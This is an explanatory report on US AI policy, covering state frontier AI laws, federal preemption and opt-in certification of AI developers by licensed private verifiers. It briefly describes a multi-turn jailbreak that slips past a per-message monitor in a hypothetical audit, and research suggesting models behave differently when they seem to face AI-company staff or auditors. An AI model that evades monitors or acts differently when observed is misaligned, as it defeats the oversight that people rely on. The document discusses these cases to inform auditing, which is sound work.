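# Private governance as a middle path between state AI mandates and federal preemption

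## The dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States

Private governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposal for government to license private bodies that would set safety standards for companies that build AI models and check their compliance. Some writers, nonprofits and state legislators offer it as a middle path in a dispute over American AI policy that has continued since 2024. The dispute is between those who want states to write their own binding rules for AI companies and those who want Congress to override state rules, with or without a national policy to replace them.

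Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies can build these models, since training one can cost more than $100 million, and each finished model serves users in every state. The state laws at issue address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. A company that builds a model is called a developer, and an organization that uses it, such as a bank or hospital, is called a deployer. Much other state AI law, such as rules on hiring or lending, concerns deployers as well as developers.

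### What states, Congress and courts can each do

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, and the most relevant here is the power to regulate commerce between states. In *AI Federalism*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that states have the stronger claim to regulate purely local questions of health and safety, while the federal government has the stronger claim on interstate commerce and national security. Frontier AI involves both, because developers sell their models nationally but any harm falls on people in particular places. Airport noise raised the same difficulty, and courts, legislatures and agencies took decades to divide authority over it.

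Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives valid federal law priority when the two conflict. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it occupies a field. Courts define these fields narrowly. Bullock notes that they have read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on building and operating nuclear plants and laws based on fears of radiation, but that many other state laws on those plants survived.

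Preemption varies in strength. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal rule, while a federal floor stops them only from demanding less. Congress can impose either one, as can an agency acting within powers Congress has given it, but a president cannot do so alone.

Tort law, which requires people and companies to pay for harm they wrongfully cause others, applies to AI developers even without an AI statute. State judges made most of this law, case by case. Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let negligence and product liability claims go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. But courts have had very little chance to decide what reasonable care means for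 a company training a frontier model.

### State mandates

California's legislature made the first major attempt at a frontier AI law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Newsom remained open to state regulation, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed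 to act.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

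New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework similar to the one California requires, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model or to undergo an outside audit, although Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement. Both laws are therefore much lighter than SB 1047, which weakens opponents' claim that state regulation threatens the industry.

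### The push for federal preemption

The first serious attempt at preemption came from the House of Representatives, which attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. It exempted some laws, including those with criminal penalties and "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI the same way they treat everything else. In the Senate, supporters renamed the moratorium a temporary pause, cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, the legal scholar Alvin Hung (2026)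 reads the vote as a clear rejection.

That reading holds for the moratorium itself, but the tally is a poor measure of senators' views on preemption in general. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove the text after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, through the annual defense bill, and failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates from December 11, 2025. In it the president called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Since an order cannot repeal a state law, this one set federal agencies to work instead:

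- The attorney general was to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and the states on that list were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its existing ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
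- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, which had to spare state rules on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

Andy Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Its task force joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state quickly agreed to pause enforcement. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, doubts that such suits can achieve much, because each targets a single law and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court ruled on the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the FTC issued a draft statement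 under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

By then the administration had turned back to Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), issued on March 20, asked for a statute that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and advised against creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) contrasts that advice with the RAISE Act, which set up a new Office of AI Transparency in New York. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would keep their general fraud, consumer protection, and child protection laws under the framework, along with their zoning powers and control over their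 own use of AI.

The administration also said that states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when a third party breaks the law with their product. The bar on regulating development would presumably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bar on penalizing developers for third-party misconduct could also affect tort law. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, a victim's suit against the developer might count as such a penalty, depending on how Congress worded the statute.

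Congress has not passed a law that settles the dispute. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act went to committee in July. It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, whose sponsors wanted to turn the main state laws on frontier AI into federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, now wants it to set minimum standards and leave stricter state laws in force.

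### The case on each side

The best argument for preemption is that the state with the strictest rule on training sets it for the whole country, including for people who had no vote in that state. This is because a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, and cannot sensibly build a separate version for each state. If several states write their own training rules, the developer faces a patchwork of different or even conflicting duties on the same product. Trump's order makes this argument and adds that compliance is hardest for start-ups.

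There is little evidence so far that state laws burden frontier AI developers. Bullock wrote in late 2025 that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, and that most of the many AI bills in state legislatures would never pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for very large companies, so the complaint about start-ups applies more to other laws. The two laws also do not seriously conflict. A developer with 15 days to report an incident in one state and 72 hours in the other can work to the shorter deadline. Even Anthropic, a frontier developer with a direct interest in the matter, has argued that courts should read preemption narrowly. Future conflicts are a more serious concern, because later states may require tests or audits that are harder to reconcile, and Bullock grants that early rules for a new technology can become hard to undo.

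Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has offered nothing in exchange. When Congress broadly preempted state law on medical devices, it supplied an elaborate federal regime in its place. Congress has also preempted state law in order to deregulate, but the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred only state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", a narrow category that lawmakers understood well after decades of experience, and most state aviation law survived. Bullock objects that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced an extremely broad category of state law with nothing, before anyone could know which problems would turn out to be local. Hung adds that such a ban ends experimentation, one of the main benefits states provide in a federal system.

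Supporters of state laws and supporters of preemption can both appeal to democratic choice. An elected legislature passed SB 53, but the law governs products that people in all fifty states use, and a considered decision by Congress not to regulate AI would also be democratic. The case for preemption is weaker at present because Congress has made no such decision.

Bullock accepts most of both arguments. He thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating of frontier development, and he proposes that each preemption clause displace state law only on the subjects that new federal rules cover. A federal whistleblower law, for example, would displace state whistleblower laws for AI and nothing else. This is the plainest compromise available, so advocates of private governance have to show why their approach is preferable to it as well as to the two opposing positions. The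 compromise's political weakness is that it needs votes from both parties in the Senate, and Jung describes Congress as gridlocked.

A middle path that does not wait for Congress would have to answer the industry's complaint about many rulebooks and the states' complaint about having no rules. The two pull against each other, since every power a state keeps to set its own terms is a chance for its terms to differ. Six tests follow from the arguments on both sides:

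1. A developer that meets one set of requirements should satisfy every participating state, and its duties should not pile up as more states join.
2. Officials who answer to voters should decide how much risk is acceptable, and should be able to overrule or dismiss the private bodies that do the checking.
3. The standards should be able to change as quickly as the models do, without a new statute each time.
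4. The checks should demand at least as much as SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do, and whoever carries them out should be willing to fail a paying client.
5. The scheme should reach the developers whose models could do the most damage, including any that would rather stay out.
6. People whom a model injures should keep a realistic way to win compensation in court.

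## How opt-in certification by licensed private bodies would work

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI companies comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They released a first version in December 2019 and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Under their proposal, government would decide what outcomes it wants from AI companies, license several private regulators whose methods can produce those outcomes, and require each company to buy oversight from one of them. They call this a regulatory market because the private regulators would compete for customers.

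Most proposals in the current American debate are looser than Hadfield and Clark's design, and the biggest difference is that they let companies decline to participate. That design is still the best place to start because it gives the clearest reason for having private regulators.

### Regulatory markets

In the law journal version of their proposal, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe two problems with the way governments have approached AI so far.

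Hadfield and Clark call one problem the technical deficit. Governments struggle to turn broad goals into precise technical requirements, and struggle even more to keep those requirements current. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not define how to measure those risks or how much risk is acceptable. Governments have hoped that private standards bodies would supply the detail. Hadfield and Clark looked at the standards produced by the largest of these bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and found mostly procedure. Under ISO's standard on managing AI, a business adopts an AI policy, picks its own objectives and documents what it does about them, which leaves the company to answer the hard technical questions itself.

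The other problem is a democratic deficit: people who do not answer to voters decide questions of value. Private standards caused little concern when engineers agreed on screw threads, or on how to stop steamboat boilers from exploding, because everyone wanted the same result. People disagree about what counts as discrimination by an algorithm, and about how much danger to accept in exchange for a more useful model. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards available in the summer of 2022, and had to agree not to share them.

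In a regulatory market, elected governments and their agencies choose the outcome, and private regulators work out how to achieve it. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.

Hadfield and Clark work through the case of biological weapons. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would award the licenses. At first they would apply a general principle, roughly that the company's testing must justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to get better at making toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means in practice and add more exact measures as results came in from the first licensees.

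Private regulators in this market compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its license. A company can switch regulators but cannot go without one. Hadfield (2026) adds in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that government can credibly threaten to revoke a license only if several regulators exist, presumably because a failed regulator's clients can then move to another.

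The closest existing model to Hadfield's proposal is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules without requiring FINRA to achieve set outcomes. Hadfield wants competition because methods for testing and monitoring AI barely exist yet, and she expects investors to fund new ones only if there is a market for them.

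The weak point is measurement, because officials have no record of attacks with AI-designed weapons comparable to their counts of car accidents. Experts who must judge whether a company's testing is good enough also need much of the knowledge that government supposedly lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to hire technical staff and fund the oversight properly. They also warn that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support several competing regulators. This is a real difficulty for frontier AI, which doesn't have many more developers than that.

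### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of the largest sources of inspiration for his proposal. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance, and later worked at the White House. He kept the competing licensed private bodies but dropped the compulsion, so a developer can refuse certification without breaking any law. In a shorter account in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he adds that a certified developer can leave at any time but then loses its legal protection.

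Much of the later criticism of private governance concerns the shift from mandatory to opt-in oversight. Developers in Hadfield and Clark's market can leave a private regulator only for another that must achieve the same outcome, while those in Ball's scheme can also give up certification and have no oversight beyond existing law. Ball sees this as an advantage because certification has to compete with the legal status quo, and developers can judge for themselves which serves them better. However, their choices cannot show which serves the public better.

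The scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission and gives it the power to license certifiers. An applicant has to show technical and legal credibility, as well as independence from industry.
2. Each certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a certifier and opts in to its oversight.
4. The certifier audits the developer once a year to confirm that it meets the standards.
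5. A certified developer gets a safe harbor, which is a rule that protects a company from specified legal claims as long as it meets certain conditions. This one covers tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing the developer's models.
6. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is a far more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness.
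7. The certifier can withdraw the developer's protection for breaking its standards. The commission, for its part, reviews each certifier periodically and can revoke its license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer that the certifier covered then loses its protection too, which Ball intends as a guard against lax certifiers.

Ball makes protection from tort claims the reward for certification because he thinks courts are poorly suited to decide how a developer should prevent misuse. This safe harbor does not cover claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, or claims over the developer's own use of its models. If a model broke out of a company's test environment and defrauded people, they could still sue the company. But a certified developer that was merely careless about preventing misuse would owe the victim nothing, even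 if it would otherwise have lost a negligence suit.

Ball offers legislators weaker versions of the safe harbor. It could apply only up to a certain scale of harm, for example $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that line, developers could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the injured party proves otherwise. A legislature could also replace the whole safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for every kind of tort claim, though Ball expects that some developers would not bother to join under that version. The version in his newsletter is stronger and would protect certified developers from all tort liability in the state.

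#### Why the company and not the model

Most frontier AI bills, like SB 1047, use a threshold, such as training cost or computing power, to define which models they cover. Ball objects that a fixed threshold soon covers models no longer at the frontier, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. It can also miss frontier models. When developers began to improve models through extra training in step-by-step reasoning, some of the resulting models fell outside thresholds that legislators had drafted before the method existed. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so there is no stable definition of a single model.

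Ball would therefore have certifiers oversee the whole company, including its security, its research practices, its general approach to risk and the models it uses only internally. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that he likens the arrangement to bank supervision. The argument about thresholds is persuasive, and SB 53 already moves in this direction by placing its duties on developers above a certain revenue. But a hospital or bank would learn little from a company's certificate about the particular model it is considering.

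#### Why several certifiers

Ball regards ordinary regulation as a monopoly, and asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one here. He expects a single regulator's rules to grow more complex and expensive over time, and thinks competition would limit this. He also expects AI to change how regulators work, for instance by writing tests for new models or monitoring companies automatically. Nobody knows yet which of these methods will work, so he wants several organizations to try different ones.

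Certifiers could also specialize. Ball suggests that one might serve developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer often cannot monitor how people use such a model, and users can remove its safeguards, so standards for closed models would not fit. Specialization makes engineering sense, but a certifier for open-weight models would have to leave out some protections that a certifier for closed models could demand, and both certificates would give developers the same safe harbor. Ball does not resolve this problem.

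#### Why the commission cannot write general rules

A federal commission would include officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and appointees of Congress and the president. A state version might include the attorney general and the heads of public research universities. Either commission could license certifiers, investigate them and the companies they certify, and revoke licenses. Ball would not give the commission broad rulemaking power because he fears political interference and a gradual expansion of its mission. Industries that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and education, could lobby a powerful commission to slow the technology down for their own benefit.

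He also limits the licensing decision. The commission should ask whether an applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certifications it proposes, with physical injury and property loss as the main concerns. If legislators want certifiers to cover another subject, they have to offer developers matching legal protection. For algorithmic bias, that would be protection under civil rights law.

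These limits bring back the democratic deficit, so Ball's scheme does poorly, at least at first, on the requirement that officials who answer to voters decide how much risk to accept. Hadfield and Clark have government set the outcome and test private regulators against it. In Ball's scheme, the legislature names the kinds of harm that matter, but the certifier's own standards determine how much risk of each kind is acceptable, and the commission can do little to object unless the certifier is negligent. Ball says lawmakers could set measurable targets later, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, once there is enough data.

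Certifiers will need people with experience at frontier developers, and some of those people will own shares in those companies. To limit conflicts of interest, Ball suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. He presents these as options for a legislature rather than fixed parts of the design.

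### Fathom's independent verification organizations

Fathom turned Ball's framework into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. Fathom calls the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs), as do most bills since late 2025.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, published in mid-2025 while the Senate was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, presents the model as an alternative to both federal preemption and a patchwork of state rules. A state or federal government sets goals for safety and acceptable risk. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) then write the technical criteria for judging whether a company has met those goals. Verification is voluntary for companies. Fathom's website for the scheme adds that the government should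 set the goals with public feedback.

The model restores the government-set outcomes that Ball left out and keeps participation voluntary, as he proposed. On paper, this clearly reduces the democratic deficit. But a legislature could still set a goal so vague, such as "reasonable safety", that the IVOs would decide in practice what it meant.

Fathom also differs from Ball in having its IVOs verify AI models and products, while Ball's certifiers assess a whole company. A verified product is more useful to a buyer, but as Ball points out, models are constantly updated, so last month's test may not describe this month's model. Fathom says that a model that stops meeting the standard will lose its certification, and that IVOs must keep revising their methods. For that to work, an IVO would need to check models far more often than once a year.

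Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) is firmer about the quality of the checking. It calls for IVOs to examine the models themselves with their own tools, rather than only confirm that a company has done what its documents describe. It also says participation should be mandatory where the risks are catastrophic, a large change from Fathom's earlier statements.

The reward for participating is the least settled part of the design. Ball's framework depends on the safe harbor, whereas Fathom wrote in 2025 that its system would favor safer products "no matter the exact carrot." Under that system, a verified company would earn a seal of approval, and a state could add protection from tort claims. In a later description of its approach, Fathom mentions a rebuttable presumption that a product complies, or the use of verification as evidence in court. Fathom's *Designing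 Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, which summarizes a February 2026 workshop in Paris, adds insurance coverage to the possible rewards.

This flexibility probably makes the model easier to pass, because a legislator who dislikes shielding AI companies from lawsuits can still support a version with no shield. It also makes the model hard to assess, because a scheme that offers only a seal would attract very different companies from one that offers broad immunity. Panelists at the Paris workshop said that industry demand for independent verification was not yet strong enough to support a market at scale, so a seal alone may not attract enough companies.

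### One developer's year

Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day of role-playing with the AI research group Transluce, in which participants took two cases through verification. In one, a model produced insecure computer code, and in the other, it produced material that encouraged self-harm.

Suppose a state has adopted Ball's framework and its commission has licensed three certifiers. Tamarack, an invented frontier developer, sells access to its models over the internet. In January it compares the certifiers' published standards and fees. One handles only open-weight models, so Tamarack chooses between the other two and applies to one called Keel. It gives Keel its security policies, its test results and a list of all its models, including one that only its own engineers use.

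Keel carries out its audit in March. It looks at several of the safeguards that Ball lists as suitable for a frontier developer:

- the security of the data that Tamarack trains its models on
- the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- the monitoring that should catch illegal requests
- the information that Tamarack publishes about risks

Most of this is in order, but the monitoring fails. In short tests, the main model refuses to help anyone break into a computer network. When Keel's testers spread the same request over three hundred messages, the model eventually writes a working attack. Tamarack's monitoring system doesn't detect the attack because it checks each message separately. Panelists at Fathom's Paris workshop described a similar gap, in which evaluators try a handful of prompts but real failures emerge only over very long conversations.

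Keel declines to issue a certificate. Tamarack can fix the problem, try the other certifier or give up on certification. It can keep selling its models without a certificate, and the only legal consequence is that it has no safe harbor. Under Hadfield and Clark's design, Tamarack would not have the option of giving up, and it would face penalties until it was in good standing with a licensed regulator.

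Tamarack chooses how to fix the problem. By June it has built a monitoring system that checks whole conversations, and has retrained the model to recognize a dangerous request split across several messages. Keel repeats its tests in July, using new attacks so that Tamarack cannot pass just by blocking the old ones. Tamarack passes, and Keel issues the certificate.

In October a customer uses Tamarack's model to write malicious software that locks a hospital out of its patient records. The hospital loses $4 million and sues both the customer and Tamarack, claiming that Tamarack carelessly failed to prevent the misuse. Tamarack shows the court its certificate, and the judge dismisses the claim against the company. The hospital can continue its suit against the customer, but the customer has disappeared. Unless it has insurance, the hospital bears the loss, even if a jury would have found Tamarack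 careless.

Small changes to the facts or to the statute would lead to a different result:

- If the attack had happened in May, before Tamarack had its certificate, the suit would have gone ahead under ordinary tort law.
- If Tamarack had switched off the new monitoring system in September to save money, and had told Keel that it was still running, the hospital could argue that the company was deceitful and that the safe harbor did not apply. Keel could also withdraw the certificate.
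- If the statute gave certified developers only a rebuttable presumption, the hospital's suit would continue, but the hospital would have to prove that Tamarack failed to take reasonable care.
- If the hospital were in a state without such a scheme, it could probably sue under that state's law, and the certificate might give Tamarack no formal protection there.

The example also shows how much depends on Keel's choice of tests. A certifier that had tested only short conversations would have issued the certificate in March, and Tamarack would have had the same safe harbor in October with a much weaker monitoring system. The commission could revoke the certifier's license afterwards, but only if it found that leaving out long conversations was negligent. Negligence would be hard to show if no other certifier tested them either.

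### How certification differs from self-regulation, auditing and licensing

In public debate, people often treat private governance as a new name for an older arrangement. The table compares it with the simplest forms of three familiar arrangements and with a regulatory market.

| Arrangement | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who writes the technical standards | Who checks | Can a developer decline? |
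|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Audit against a government rule | Government | Government | An outside auditor | No, if the audit is compulsory |
| License before release | Government | Government | Government | Only by not releasing the model |
| Regulatory market | Government | Private regulators | Private regulators | No |
| Private governance, 2025 framework | Mostly the certifiers | The certifiers | The certifiers | Yes |
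| IVO model, as of 2025 | Government | The IVOs | The IVOs | Yes |

In pure self-regulation, a developer writes its own safety policy and judges whether it has followed it. Hadfield and Clark point out that frontier developers already do serious safety work, including red-teaming, but that their executives and board members decide what counts as good enough. Under certification, an outside body makes that judgment and can take away something the developer values. As with self-regulation, the developer chooses whether to take part, so one that expects to fail can stay out. The only remedy for this in Ball's framework and Fathom's 2025 model is to make the reward for certification larger.

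A certifier has much more discretion than an ordinary auditor. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. Anyone with the questions can check whether a chatbot complies. The rule is clear, but its effect on the quality and cost of the models is unknown, and it could become outdated as soon as users find new ways to phrase a request. A certifier can change its test the following week. But because it also decides what the test is, a bad certifier can do more damage than a bad auditor, which makes the commission's supervision more important.

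Under private governance, certifiers need licenses but developers don't, so the government can't keep a model off the market by withholding a license, as it can with a new medicine. If Keel had permanently refused to certify Tamarack, Tamarack could have continued selling the model that wrote the attack, subject to the same laws as any developer that had never applied.

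## Whether private experts can set better rules than a government agency

Certifiers would decide how to test AI developers and, in Ball's version, how much risk to accept. Supporters justify this discretion mainly by claiming that private experts would know more than a government agency and act faster. Ball gives a full version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, so detailed rules soon go out of date.
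2. Government agencies lack the staff, money and modern tools to keep up.
3. A specialist private body faces a smaller information gap, meaning that it can learn more than an agency about what goes on inside a developer. It also has lower transaction costs, because it can write, monitor and enforce rules more cheaply.
4. A single regulator gives every group that AI threatens one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down.
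5. Competing private bodies will therefore write better standards than an agency would, and revise them sooner.

Ball wrote this in 2025, before he joined OpenAI, which his scheme would protect from some lawsuits. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes him in his new role in July 2026.

### Speed

Statutes go out of date quickly, but a legislature can leave the technical detail to an agency and let it revise the rules. A private certifier should therefore be compared with an agency that has rulemaking power. In the United States, the certifier could probably revise its rules faster, because an agency usually has to publish a draft rule, take public comments and defend the result in court.

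Governments can act quickly, though. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a state standards body had turned them into numerical tests by 2024. Hadfield and Clark link this speed to one-party rule, which lets officials intervene directly in companies.

Revising tests quickly also helps only if certifiers know how to design good ones. The research group Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a model might also behave differently for an auditor. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in *Can independent AI auditors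 keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

### Staff, money and tools

There is some evidence that government can hire AI experts. Ball acknowledges in a footnote that the American and British AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, have by most accounts hired capable people despite fixed pay scales and slow recruitment. He therefore leaves hiring off his list of problems specific to government. Hadfield and Clark still see recruitment as an obstacle, but they worry more that engineers in public jobs have little incentive to invent new methods of oversight.

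The institutes' record doesn't settle the matter, because testing models is a narrower job than writing and enforcing binding rules. Opinion is also divided on the testing itself. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer published *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Ball has better evidence that government agencies are short of money. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips. Although these controls have often had support from both parties, Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and the bureau relies on outdated computer systems. When Ball wrote, a senator had warned that it could lose a further 10.5 percent of its funding. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private bodies more generously. He also thinks that overseeing AI will require AI tools, which agencies tend to adopt late.

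But private governance also needs a public body with the money and expertise to license certifiers and catch lax ones. Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing, which certified much of its own work, as a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to oversee the company properly before the 737 MAX crashes. A Congress that underfunds a regulator could just as easily underfund a commission that licenses certifiers.

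Hadfield and Clark expect some savings because government would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The savings would be small for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a commission might have to oversee almost as many certifiers as an agency would developers.

### Information and cost

Ball's argument about the information gap depends on trust. He thinks developers will share more with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use the information against them. Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators in late 2026, which no statute required, partly supports him. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,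 2026) adds that the team has company equipment and workspace.

The developer still controlled much of what the public could learn. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

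Working closely with a company can also make an auditor less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he fears that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

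A licensed certifier would have more leverage than METR has now, because it could refuse a certificate to a developer that withheld evidence. But an agency with legal power to inspect would have even more, because a developer can stop working with an opt-in certifier. Private bodies therefore have an advantage mainly over agencies that depend on companies' cooperation.

Ball's claim about lower transaction costs rests on economic theory, and he gives no figures. Private bodies may write and enforce rules more cheaply than an agency, but several certifiers would pay for overlapping tests, and the public would pay for the commission.

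### Lobbying

Ball's argument about lobbying comes from public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own interests. Economists in this field usually worry that companies will capture their regulator. Ball also worries about the industries that AI threatens, because they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A general AI regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where any of them could seek rules that make AI slower to develop or less useful. One such rule would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with that profession's work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example.

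This is a good reason not to give one agency general power over AI, but a weaker reason to oppose an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, as SB 53 does. A lawyers' association would struggle to use a rule about biological weapons to keep AI from drafting contracts. The Nevada example also comes from a legislature, which could pass such a bill whether or not certifiers existed. Ball accepts this, since he wants elected politicians to settle these conflicts openly.

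Competition among certifiers could limit the influence of threatened professions, because no single certifier would control the whole industry. Ball himself calls this protection imperfect. It also would not limit the influence of developers, who would choose and pay their certifiers.

### The supply of qualified auditors

Ball's conclusion requires enough qualified people outside the AI companies to staff several certifiers. Chiodo says that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Current audit teams are small by this standard. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside groups on November 16. The table lists these groups, the evaluators that Anthropic has named, and some commercial firms that could compete for the work.

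| Organization | What it is | Work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit evaluator | Six staff at Anthropic; two assessments planned with OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | AI safety research group | Six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer |
| Transluce | Nonprofit research lab | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Company that studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs at OpenAI |
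| SecureBio | Biosecurity nonprofit | Evaluator for Anthropic |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | Evaluator for Anthropic |
| Booz Allen | Defense and technology contractor | Evaluates AI systems for clients |
| Schellman | Cybersecurity assessment firm | Sells AI assurance services |

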